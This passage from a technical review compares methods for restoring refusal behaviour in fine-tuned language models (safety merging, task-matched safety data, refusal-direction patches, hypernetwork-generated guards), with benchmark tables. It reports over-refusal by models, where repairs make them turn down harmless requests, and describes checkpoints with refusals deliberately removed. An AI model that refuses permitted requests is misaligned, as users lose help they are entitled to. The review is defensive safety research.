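The three Llama-2 models refused every general prompt but answered between 8.5% and 28.8% of the harmful requests from their own fields. A developer who had tested them only on AdvBench would have seen no problem. The repair clearly helped in four of the five cases. For Llama-2 in finance, harmful answers fell from 12 to 10, which could easily be chance.

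Chhabra and colleagues don't report how the original chat models did on the field-specific lists, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning caused these failures or the chat models already had them. If the chat models already had them, SPECTRA would be extending refusal to new harms instead of restoring it, which would be a stronger result.

On average, SafeMERGE made the models wrongly refuse 15 percentage points more of the ordinary instructions, even though these prompts did not sound dangerous. The SafeMERGE and *SafeCOMM* papers did not measure this kind of over-refusal.

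However, the figure may not apply to SafeMERGE's own experiments. Merging barely changed IFEval instruction-following scores in those experiments, and a model that refused one instruction in seven would presumably have done worse. Chhabra and colleagues were testing a rival method on other people's published models, and they don't report its settings or how much harm it prevented. A weaker merge might have caused fewer refusals. Still, the result means that a merged model needs a false-refusal test before use, especially in a field where users ask about drugs or fraud for legitimate reasons.

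*SoSBench* (2025), a test of harmful requests in six sciences, reports that models specialised in a science were no safer than general ones, and that safety fine-tuning after specialisation was often insufficient. A biology model was the most harmful of those tested. In *TRIDENT* (2025), which covers finance, medicine and law, several law and finance models had the worst safety scores. Neither result shows whether a general reference would have helped, but both suggest that developers can't assume a specialised model is safe because the model they started with was.

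Field-specific safety data can also come from written rules. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a Qwen2.5 chat model directly from safety policies for medicine, law and finance, because many fields have regulations before they have good training examples. Of the methods compared, it had the lowest harmfulness on both legal tests, and it largely preserved performance in the field. The experiments also measured how often the model answered safe requests. A developer could use similar training to build a reference for a field with no public safety dataset, though the experiments did not involve merging.

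### When the chat model itself does not recognise the harm

Chat models differ greatly in how well they handle medical harm, which limits what a repair can restore. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with MedHarm, a list of 1,100 dangerous medical queries in ten categories, including covert poisoning and lethal drug interactions. About 40% use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. GPT-5 judged the answers.

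Llama-3.1-8B's chat model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, compared with 20.7% for Qwen2.5-7B's. Restoring a Qwen2.5 task model to its original safety level would therefore still leave about one answer in five unsafe. Repair could make a much larger difference for Llama-3.1. UltraMedical, a medical version of it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, and 47.5% of its answers contained concrete instructions that someone could follow. Another medical version gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so medical training does not have to cause this much damage. Nobody seems to have repaired UltraMedical with a general reference and tested it on MedHarm, which would be a much harder test than TeleHarm.

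MedHarm also gives some reassurance about general judges. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a smaller relative of the judge in *SafeCOMM*, identified 98.6% of the queries as harmful. But it also wrongly blocked 7.4% of ordinary clinical questions, and a harmful question is easier to spot than a harmful detail in a technical answer.

### Harms that refusal does not prevent

A model can also do harm by answering a reasonable question badly, for example by confidently telling a patient that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. A reference trained on refusals hasn't been trained on examples of correct doses or interactions, so there is no reason to expect it to improve the advice. At worst, it could make the model refuse to answer and leave the patient without a warning.

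Most of the scores in this field can't detect either failure. Han and colleagues treat refusal as the preferred response to every request in their test, which makes sense for requests to falsify records but not for questions about treatment. MedHarm has a separate score for safe helpfulness, which rewards answers that leave out dangerous details but still give useful guidance. Judged on harmfulness alone, adding the Llama-Guard filter to Llama-3.1 would look like an improvement, because it reduced unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also reduced the helpfulness score from 96.2% to 1.3%.

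Other medical tests are meant to cover more of these problems. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests for medication errors in simulated consultations. *CARES* has over 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, including harmless ones, and Chen et al. (2025) found that many models refuse safe questions when the wording is unusual. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) found that models had improved more in medical accuracy than in safety, so a developer can't rely on better medical knowledge to make a model safe either.

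SafeMERGE's formula could also be used with a reference trained on good advice instead of refusals. A developer could pair questions about drug interactions with correct answers and warnings, train an adapter on them and merge it in the same way. This probably would not work as well. A fifth of a refusal update may be enough to make a model refuse, because the model has already learned to refuse, but it may take more than a fifth of an update that teaches a safe dose for the model to state the dose correctly.

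## Experiments that match the safety data to the fine-tuning task

Matching the safety data to the task can make a model safer, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a reference model on task-matched data and merges it into a finished task model. The existing experiments change either the safety training that comes before fine-tuning or the fine-tuning itself. They lead to conflicting advice, partly because researchers mean two different things by "match".

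In some experiments, researchers choose safety data that resemble the task data in subject, wording or format. In others, they choose examples of the refusals that training on the task would make the model forget first. The same example can meet both criteria. Suppose a task trains a model to write numbered lists, and a safety example shows the model refusing to list numbered ways to forge a cheque. The request looks like the task data, and training on the task would probably weaken that refusal. Hsiung and colleagues' similarity study implies that a developer should leave this example out of the safety data, while DualSelect would probably include it.

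### Safety data that resemble the task

Hsiung and colleagues did their own safety training on base models, so they could vary the safety data. Their pool was 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. To measure similarity, they ran every safety example $z'$ and every task example $z$ through a model with no safety training and recorded its internal state $f$ at the last token of the answer. Each safety example's score is its average cosine similarity to the task data $D$:

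$$s(z')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\cos\big(f(z'),f(z)\big).$$

They trained one model on the highest-scoring examples, one on the lowest-scoring and one on a random selection, using 1,000 or 5,000 examples for each, and then fine-tuned all of them on the task. Two of the four tasks were meant to be harmful. One was 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and the other was 100 lists from Alpaca, which are harmless in content but known to damage safety. The remaining two were Alpaca and SAMSum. The table gives HEx-PHI harmfulness scores after fine-tuning for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

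| Task | Llama-2-7B, high similarity | Random | Low similarity | Llama-2-13B, high similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Harmful answers | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance, since the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of about four points. But the low-similarity model was safer than the high-similarity one in 31 of 32 comparisons, by six points on average, counting those with two Gemma-2 models and the smaller safety sets.

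Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In their view, safety data close to the task cover a narrow range of inputs, and fine-tuning fits the same range so closely that it overwrites what the model learned there. They argue that the differences must be in how well the safety lasts, because the three kinds of safety data produced equally safe models before fine-tuning. That premise is true of Llama-2-7B but not of the other three models. The next table averages over all four tasks and both sizes of safety set.

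| Model | Before fine-tuning, high similarity | Before, low similarity | After fine-tuning, high similarity | After, low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.3% | 14.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 23.3% | 17.5% | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.0% | 31.5% | 81.3% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.3% | 12.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

The average gap was already 4.5 points before fine-tuning and grew to only 6.0 afterwards, and for Gemma-2-9B it shrank. High-similarity data may be worse safety data to begin with, perhaps because they cover fewer kinds of harm. Overfitting could still explain the increase, but the study is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the final scores alone.

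The amount of safety data mattered more than how it was selected. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or SAMSum, models trained on the whole pool of 7,774 examples were safer than those trained on the 5,000 least similar examples in seven of eight cases. The 5,000-example comparison understates any effect of similarity, because any two sets of that size from the pool share at least 2,226 examples.

### A second test of low similarity

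Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, tried the low-similarity rule on other safety data and got a very different result. They trained Llama-2-7B on selected safety examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly from GSM8K, with 0% to 30% harmful data mixed in. The table averages harmfulness scores over those mixtures. Each selection uses a little under half of the BeaverTails pool and about half of the other pool, RepNoise-Refusal.

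| Safety data | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random selection | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Least similar to the task | 76.7% | 29.3% |
| Pharmacist's selection | 61.6% | 25.9% |

On BeaverTails, choosing the least similar examples was much worse than choosing at random, even when the task data contained nothing harmful (76.0% versus 59.7%). The same happened with two other tasks and two other models. On the second pool, how the examples were chosen made almost no difference.

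The quality of the answers could explain the disagreement. Hsiung and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails answers with ones from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which are consistently firm refusals, whereas Liu and colleagues apparently kept the originals. A search for examples unlike mathematics problems may select odd or badly answered ones, which does little damage if every answer in the pool is good. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that dissimilarity alone is not enough for complex datasets. Developers should check which examples the low-similarity rule selects before following it.

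### Similar safety data during fine-tuning

When safety data are part of the fine-tuning itself, examples that resemble the task seem to help. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with 10% harmful data added, and supplied safety examples equal to 3% of the task data. They tested ordinary mixing and a stricter method that checks the safety loss after every task step. If the loss is above a limit $\tau$, the method takes a corrective step down the safety gradient $g$:

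$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \min\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}-\tau}{\lVert g\rVert^2},\,\eta\right) g,$$

where $\eta$ caps the size of the correction. The table shows average ASR over four kinds of harmful data. With no safety data at all, it was 87.9%.

| Safety examples | Ordinary mixing | With corrective steps |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the fine-tuning data | 82.1% | 58.8% |
| Random | 73.6% | 15.9% |
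| Most similar | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Similar but varied | 74.9% | 9.5% |

Selecting the safety examples most similar to the fine-tuning task worked no better than selecting at random, and selecting the least similar worked worst. Only selecting for both similarity and variety beat random selection, and only with corrective steps. SPARD favors variety by multiplying a set's similarity scores by a determinant that shrinks as the examples become more alike. For two examples with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 0.75 when $c$ is 0.5 and about 0.10 for near-duplicates with $c$ at 0.95.

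Similarity has a slightly different meaning in SPARD than in the earlier studies. SPARD scores a safety example by its single closest match in the fine-tuning data, and that data included harmful prompts drawn from the same collections as the safety examples. The closest match to a harmful prompt with a refusal will usually be another harmful prompt rather than a mathematics problem, so the experiment mostly shows that safety data should resemble the attack. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also note that if the task comes from a field far from any available safety data, the similarity scores become nearly equal and the method selects for variety alone. Telecoms could easily be such a field.

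Matching only the format avoids this problem. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) paraphrases safety examples to mimic the user's task data, and favours this over other ways of mixing them into that data. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) rewrites just 50 safety examples in the style of the fine-tuning data, such as poetry. Across three models and six styles, it finds that this protects better than the other defences tested.

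Timing may explain part of the conflict with Hsiung and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning after safety training has ended can overwrite whatever the safety data and the task have in common, whereas keeping the safety examples in the training data continues to correct the model where they overlap. However, Liu and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, since they also did the safety training first.

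### How DualSelect chooses safety examples

DualSelect, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, selects safety examples by the damage the task would do to them. It starts with a short period of ordinary task training to estimate the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$. It then repeats four steps in each epoch:

1. For every example $j$ in a pool of harmful prompts with safe answers, compute the loss $\ell_j$, which is high if the model is currently unlikely to give the safe answer, and the gradient $g_j$.
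2. Score each example by its loss and its conflict with the task, and keep the top tenth:
$$a_j=\ell_j-\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g_j,\,g_{\text{task}}).$$
3. In each batch of task data, prefer the examples that the model already fits well and whose gradients agree with the average gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of the selected safety examples. Keep enough of them to cover 90% of the text the model trains on.
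4. Update the model with both gradients:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g_{\text{task}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}),\qquad \rho=0.2.$$

If the cosine in step 2 is negative, a training step that improves the task makes the safe answer less likely. Suppose $\mu/\lambda=1$ and the task gradient is $(1,0)$. Safety example A has loss 0.5 and gradient $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, so it scores $0.5+0.8=1.3$. Example B has loss 1.0 and gradient $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so it scores $1.0-0.6=0.4$. DualSelect ranks A above B, although the model is currently worse at B. For a task with the opposite gradient, A scores −0.3 and B scores 1.6, so DualSelect ranks B above A.

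The correction in step 4 is fairly small. With A selected, the combined gradient is $(0.84,\,0.12)$. A step along it still makes A's safe answer less likely, but the drop is a quarter smaller than with the task step alone. Preventing the drop entirely would take $\rho=0.8$. In the experiments with $\rho=0.2$, 72% of updates pointed in a direction that improved the selected safety examples. Raising $\rho$ to 0.8 increased this to 79% but slightly reduced both safety and task performance.

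### What task matching adds

The most useful experiment changes only the safety examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations, with the same selected task examples in every run. A judge model compared each answer with that of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the safety score is the win rate, where 50 would mean no difference. The score averages results on HEx-PHI and on conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset.

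| How the safety examples are chosen | Uses the task's gradient | Chosen again each epoch | Safety win rate | Time, relative to ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | No | 80.83 | 1.11 |
| At random | No | Yes | 81.71 | 1.18 |
| Highest loss | No | No | 82.94 | 1.15 |
| High loss, agrees with the task | Yes | Yes | 83.86 | 1.30 |
| High loss, conflicts with the task | Yes | No | 84.48 | 1.24 |
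| High loss, conflicts with the task (DualSelect) | Yes | Yes | 87.98 | 1.34 |

DualSelect beat the best fixed set of safety examples by 3.5 points and random examples by 7.2, with no loss of task performance. That fixed set was already matched to the task, because it was chosen using the task's gradient. The best selection made without knowledge of the task took the examples with the highest loss and scored 82.94. Selecting examples once by their conflict with the task added 1.5 points, and repeating the selection every epoch added another 3.5.

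Most of the benefit of task matching in this experiment came from adapting as fine-tuning went on. Choosing new random examples each epoch added only 0.9 points, so the benefit comes from measuring the conflict again and not just from seeing fresh data. A developer could train a reference on examples that conflict with a particular task, but the reference would be finished before the merge and could not adapt during fine-tuning.

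The comparison probably favours DualSelect somewhat, because the fixed task examples were the ones DualSelect had picked to suit its own safety examples. Its advantage over the best fixed choice was larger on the HH conversations (4.9 points) than on HEx-PHI (2.1). The safety pool comes from the same Anthropic collection as those conversations, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the test. About a fifth of the task data was potentially unsafe. The researchers also tested the complete method on GSM8K, where it reduced ASR from 38.4% to 14.6%, but they did not repeat the comparison of safety examples there.

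### Do different tasks need different safety examples?

In one of two further checks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,024 safety prompts and measured how far 50 steps of fine-tuning moved the model's predictions on them from the original chat model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Compared with training on the task alone, safety examples matched to each batch reduced the median drift by 0.046 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and a fixed conflicting set reduced it by 0.025. This supports matching, but the paper doesn't report the total drift, so 0.046 could be most of it or a small part.

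The other check compared the safety examples selected for different batches of task data. The average overlap, measured as the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either, was 0.19. The paper gives 0.010 as the overlap expected by chance, but that is the value for selections of 2% of the pool. The main experiments selected 10%, for which the overlap expected by chance is about 0.053. If this check also selected 10%, two batches shared about a third of their safety examples on average, compared with a tenth by chance.

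This result is mixed evidence for reuse. A third of the selected examples stayed the same from batch to batch, which suggests that some refusals are vulnerable to many kinds of training. A general reference could concentrate on those. Some of the variation in the other two-thirds is probably noise, since a gradient from a single batch is a rough estimate. But the types of harm in the selected examples also varied with the type of task, such as coding, writing or mathematics, and noise would not explain that as easily.

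The gradients are also relevant to the theoretical argument that safety and task updates barely interact. The average cosine between the gradients of the selected safety examples and those of the retained task examples was 0.019 with the usual correction and −0.031 without it. They were nearly perpendicular on average, even though DualSelect picks safety examples for their conflict with the task. The average conflict is small partly because the method also discards the task examples that conflict most. The choice of safety examples still changed the win rate by several points, so a small average conflict does not mean that a developer can ignore it.

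### Harms that general safety data miss

General safety data sometimes fail almost completely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on advice that is good in one context but bad in another. In one experiment, the training examples encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about the personal data of app users. The share of unacceptable answers to such privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% afterwards. The models still did well on general safety tests.

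The researchers mixed 500 to 4,000 general safety examples into the 1,000 task examples. They separately tried the 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, which is the source of SafeMERGE's references. Neither reliably reduced the problem, but adding good answers to privacy questions reduced it substantially.

Safety data from the task's own field might not have helped here, because the training was about research and the harm was to app users. The useful safety data came from the field where the harm appeared. The models' internal representations of the privacy questions were similar to those of the training questions, so a search for safety data similar to the task might have found the privacy questions. The low-similarity rule would have tended to discard them.

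Bakman and colleagues mixed safety data into training and did not test merging, but a reference trained on refusals is unlikely to restore good privacy advice, just as it is unlikely to supply correct drug doses. SafeMERGE might weaken the bad advice by shrinking the task update, but it would weaken the good advice too. Choosing the reference by its DirectHarm score would not reveal the problem.

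### Better safety data without knowing the task

A developer can also select safety data without using the task, which keeps the reference reusable. Pharmacist learns a weight for each safety example. It simulates a training step on the weighted safety data followed by a step on harmful data, and raises the weights of examples that leave the model safest after both. The selection took 3.9 hours and is needed only once per pool. In Liu and colleagues' main test on BeaverTails, it lowered harmfulness modestly, by 3.5 points compared with a random selection and by 0.5 compared with the whole pool.

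*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. Its method looks for prompts that the chat model handles badly. It averages the model's internal states over a set of refusals and over a set of harmful answers, then scores any answer by how much closer it is to the refusals. A safety example's value is the score of its safe answer minus the score of the chat model's own answer to the same prompt. With 1% of safety data added to the task data, the average ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over seven tasks was 13.7% with the selected examples and 59.2% with random ones.

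Like DualSelect's loss term, this score favours examples the model has not learned, but it depends only on the chat model, so the same selection can be used for every task. It may suit a SafeMERGE reference particularly well, because a chat model has little to learn from requests it already refuses. However, the experiment used mixing and compared the selected examples with random ones, so it does not show how much task matching would add.

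### What carries over to a merged reference

Hsiung and colleagues' overfitting explanation applies only if the model trains on the task after learning safety. A SafeMERGE reference never trains on the task, so there is no reason to avoid safety data that resemble the task. Their finding is more relevant to the choice of chat model. They suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several models with different safety data and pick the one whose data least resemble the customer's. This would reduce reuse at an earlier stage, because each chat model would need its own reference.

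DualSelect's way of scoring conflict carries over more easily. Once the task model is finished, a developer can measure the damage to each safety example directly, as the increase in its loss:

$$d_j=\ell_j(\theta_{\text{task}})-\ell_j(\theta_{\text{chat}})\approx g_j^\top\Delta_f,$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the task update and $g_j$ is the gradient at the chat model. Since the task update points roughly against the task gradient, a large $d_j$ means roughly the same thing as a large conflict in DualSelect. Measuring it takes no training, only a pass through the pool with each model. A reference trained on the examples with the highest $d_j$ would be task-matched, but the developer would have to train a new one for each task.

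The benefit of matching the safety data to each task seems likely to be small. In the DualSelect experiment, a single measurement of conflict raised the win rate by 1.5 points, and calibrating SafeGene's adapter for each task improved ASR by only 1.4 points. These figures come from different methods and measures, so they are only a rough guide. DualSelect takes 1.34 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra time across twenty similar tasks would equal about seven ordinary runs. It also requires control over the training.

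### The missing experiment

A direct test would train references on equal amounts of general, domain-specific and task-matched safety data, merge each one by the same rule, and compare the results. Medicine is the easiest field to start with because MedSafetyBench has 900 examples for training and 900 requests for testing, whereas TeleHarm is too small to distinguish between two good references. The fine-tuning tasks could be PubMedQA and GSM8K; SafeMERGE has already repaired models fine-tuned on each.

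| Reference | Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| General | 900 random examples from a large general pool | Whether one reference is enough |
| Medical | MedSafetyBench's 900 examples | Whether data from the field work better |
| Matched to PubMedQA | The 900 examples most damaged by PubMedQA | Whether matching helps on the same task |
| Matched to GSM8K | The 900 examples most damaged by GSM8K | Whether matching to a different task works as well |
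| Empty | None (an adapter full of zeros) | How much comes from shrinking the task update |

The matched references should draw on a combined pool of general and medical examples. The pool needs to be several times larger than 900 examples, or the matched sets will overlap as heavily as Hsiung and colleagues' 5,000-example sets did. One model should write all the safe answers, to avoid the difference in style that complicates Han and colleagues' comparison. Each reference should train for the same number of steps, with three random seeds. Every reference should also use the same merge settings. A second comparison should adjust the merge strengths until task accuracy is equal, because a reference could otherwise look safer just by erasing more of what the model learned about the task.

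Every merged model and the original chat model need scores for general harms, medical harms and over-refusal. The general-harm prompts should vary in style. Lyu and colleagues point out that most of Bianchi and colleagues' safety prompts are single commands, much like those in AdvBench and DirectHarm. When they mixed these examples into GSM8K training, ASR on both benchmarks fell to nearly zero, perhaps partly because of this resemblance. The over-refusal test should include XSTest and ordinary medical questions about doses and drug interactions.

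If the general reference did about as well as the others on every score, the case for reuse would be much stronger. If each matched reference scored best only on its own task, the damage would differ between tasks in a way that one reference can't fully repair. The medical reference could also score best on both tasks and on general harms, as medical data did in Han and colleagues' experiment. That would suggest its examples were simply better, and a developer could reuse that reference everywhere.

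With 900 medical test prompts, the difference between 5% and 2.5% harmful answers would be 2.8 standard errors. Training the four non-empty references three times each, at ten epochs per run, would process 108,000 safety examples, counting repeats. That is about as many examples as two GSM8K fine-tuning runs process.

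## Released checkpoints and other base models: how far reuse extends

Most of the task models in these experiments came from short training runs that the researchers controlled. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public collection often doesn't know what data it was trained on, or even which model it was built from. In the broadest audit of such models, a shared safety patch reduced harmful answers on average, but seven of the 20 models tested ended with a worse overall score. A developer can't merge a reference into a model built on different base weights, and needs another way to make that model safe.

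### An audit of published models

*Safety Direction Adapter* audits checkpoints (saved versions of models) from Hugging Face, the main public collection. The researchers found 2,688 models derived from four small base models. Of the 1,298 descriptions that passed a keyword filter, only 147 documented any safety aim or measure. The researchers then chose a varied set of models by hand, favouring well-documented ones and including some with their refusals deliberately removed, so the averages are not estimates for the whole collection.

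The main panel has nine Llama-3.2-1B and five Qwen3-1.7B checkpoints. Eleven are fine-tuned models, two are the official chat models, and one is a base model. The table shows how each checkpoint's scores differ from the official chat model's, in percentage points. "Distance" is the size of the weight change in one middle-layer matrix, relative to the chat model's weights. The last column gives the patch's effect on the average of four scores: general safety, cybersecurity safety, acceptance of harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning.

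| Checkpoint | ASR, general harms | ASR, cyberattacks | False refusals | Distance | Effect of patch on average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | +17.5 | +34.5 | −3.5 | 18.3% | +6.1 |
| Llama, conversation (Aegis) | +14.2 | +29.9 | +0.8 | 18.3% | +6.5 |
| Llama, code | +3.1 | +2.1 | −12.6 | 18.3% | −2.0 |
| Llama, function calling | +5.7 | −4.3 | +1.7 | 1.3% | +5.7 |
| Llama, cyber threat assessment | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 3.8% | −1.1 |
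| Llama, refusals removed | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 | 3.4% | +1.1 |
| Llama, API calls | +1.1 | +4.9 | +0.9 | 0.9% | +4.1 |
| Llama, step-by-step instructions (Vikhr) | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 | 2.4% | −1.8 |
| Qwen, competitive programming | +13.5 | +15.8 | +9.0 | 1.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen, "harmful" instructions | +2.7 | −2.9 | +18.6 | 0.2% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, guardrail | −0.5 | +4.3 | +23.0 | 1.3% | +5.7 |
| Qwen, tool use | −18.5 | −8.2 | +29.7 | 0.1% | +5.2 |

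The type of task is a poor predictor of the damage from fine-tuning. One programming model lost far more safety than the other, and Aegis, whose training data came from a content-safety collection, was the least safe of the fine-tuned Llama models. The main change in three of the four Qwen models was that they refused many more harmless requests.

The weights of Aegis, the Llama code model and the base model are all 18.3% away from the chat model's. The makers of Aegis and the code model probably started from the base model, so their models never had the official safety training, which may explain Aegis's results. Without these three models, the Llama panel's ASR rises by an average of only 0.9 points on general harms and falls by 5.6 points on cyberattacks. Much of the apparent damage from fine-tuning may therefore be due to some models starting without safety training.

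### The patch and its incomplete recovery

The researchers compare harmful and harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, to find a refusal direction for each block of the chat model. With $v$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ as one of the block's output matrices, the patch is

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v v^\top W,$$

with $\lambda=0.2$ for the small models and 0.4 for larger ones. For an input $x$, it adds $\lambda\,(v^\top Wx)\,v$ to the block's output. With $\lambda=0.2$, that is a fifth of what the chat model's own matrix would have produced along the refusal direction. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. A developer can then load the patch into any checkpoint of the same family as a removable adapter.

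The next table averages over the fine-tuned models, counting the Llama base model as one of them. It includes two supplementary panels of larger models, each with four fine-tuned versions.

| Family | Version | ASR, general | ASR, cyber | False refusals | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chat model | 44.2% | 39.0% | 72.6% | 16.9% |
| | Fine-tuned | 49.1% | 43.9% | 70.0% | 7.3% |
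| | Patched | 40.7% | 40.9% | 72.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chat model | 36.0% | 37.7% | 53.6% | 31.2% |
| | Fine-tuned | 35.3% | 39.9% | 73.7% | 22.0% |
| | Patched | 31.8% | 31.0% | 75.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat model | 35.4% | 25.1% | 64.9% | 36.5% |
| | Fine-tuned | 34.0% | 33.4% | 68.7% | 23.1% |
| | Patched | 32.8% | 29.5% | 73.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Chat model | 45.0% | 33.5% | 55.4% | 51.4% |
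| | Fine-tuned | 47.3% | 33.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% |
| | Patched | 41.7% | 30.4% | 66.5% | 40.5% |

The patch lowered both kinds of ASR and raised false refusals in every family. It recovered almost none of the lost knowledge and reasoning, which is unsurprising for a patch that targets refusal. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. The programming model, which had lost the most overall of the four Qwen3-1.7B models, barely changed, and three Llama-3.2-1B models got worse on average. The patch's effect was only weakly related to how far each model's refusal direction had turned.

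They also tested RESTA by adding the same safety vector at the same strength to all eight small Llama models. This is the closest available test of a shared weight merge on models with unknown recipes. RESTA lowered ASR on general harms by 5.9 points and false refusals by 1.6. Its average gain across the four scores was 2.3 points, the same as the patch's. SafetyLock, which changes the model's activations while it runs, lowered ASR about as much as RESTA but raised false refusals by 13.8 points.

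All of these scores depend on unreliable judges. Three language models voted on each answer, almost always choosing between two labels, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Three judges guessing at random between two labels would all agree 25% of the time. On the small Llama models, the patch improved general safety by 8.5 points under the majority vote and by 12.1 with the Qwen judge alone, but showed no benefit with either of the other two judges alone. The direction of the result is plausible, but the audit can't establish its size. The researchers also used prompts from the same benchmarks to find the refusal directions, although they kept separate prompts for the test.

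### Generating a safety component for each checkpoint

*HyperSafe* handles differences between checkpoints by generating a new safety component for each checkpoint. The component is a side network with 3–4% as many weights as the main model. It reads the main model's internal states as that model processes a prompt, then scores the prompt from 0 to 1. If the score reaches 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the main model answers with its weights unchanged.

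A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces the side network's weights. To prepare its training data, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model separately on each of 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model. They summarised each fine-tuned model by its average internal state in each layer across 50 prompts from its task. The hypernetwork learned to generate a side network from this summary. For a new checkpoint, a developer runs 50 task prompts and generates the side network in under a minute, with no further training.

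The researchers held out four of 22 datasets in each of three rounds, giving 12 unseen checkpoints for each chat model. The table shows averages over those checkpoints and includes the one-example repair by Zhang and colleagues, as the HyperSafe researchers ran it.

| Chat model | Measure | Chat model | Fine-tuned | One-example repair | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
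| | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| | Task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| | Task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |

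HyperSafe reduced average rates of 19–31% to nearly zero, and no held-out checkpoint stayed above 0.7%. The rates before repair are less certain. For the Llama model fine-tuned on ARC, the paper reports a BeaverTails rate of 41.7% in the main results but 8.6% in a later comparison. Both figures fall to zero after the repair.

A developer reuses the hypernetwork here, but the safety component itself changes with each checkpoint. It is unclear how much that adaptation contributes. When the researchers removed the task-specific prompts, average accuracy on four held-out tasks fell only from 61.6% to 60.1%, and harmful answers rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. When they attached side networks generated for LoRA models, unchanged, to fully fine-tuned models for the same tasks, harmful answers fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. One fixed side network might do almost as well on every checkpoint, and testing that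 would take little compute.

The researchers made all the checkpoints themselves with the same LoRA settings, so the test covers unseen tasks but not unknown training recipes. They did not measure refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama's accuracy fell by 3.5 points on AG News and by 3.4 on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, possibly because the side network blocked some harmless prompts.

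Preparation takes a lot of compute. Training 18 side networks for three epochs on about 7,000 harmful examples requires roughly 378,000 passes over safety examples, compared with 10,000 for a SafeMERGE reference trained on 1,000 examples. Each chat model also needs its own hypernetwork.

### Why a merged reference is tied to one model

Merging adds numbers that occupy the same position in two weight matrices, so the matrices must have the same shape. Llama-3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and Qwen2-7B with 3,584, so a developer can't add an adapter from one to the other. Wang and colleagues therefore limit SafeGene to models with compatible architectures. Even a checkpoint from the right family can have matrices of the wrong shape. One Qwen3.5-27B model in the audit had been pruned, meaning its maker had removed parts of it, and the patch fitted only some of its matrices.

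Matching shapes are not enough, because the same position can do different jobs in two models. Suppose a layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)=(W_2P^\top)\,\sigma(PW_1x),$$

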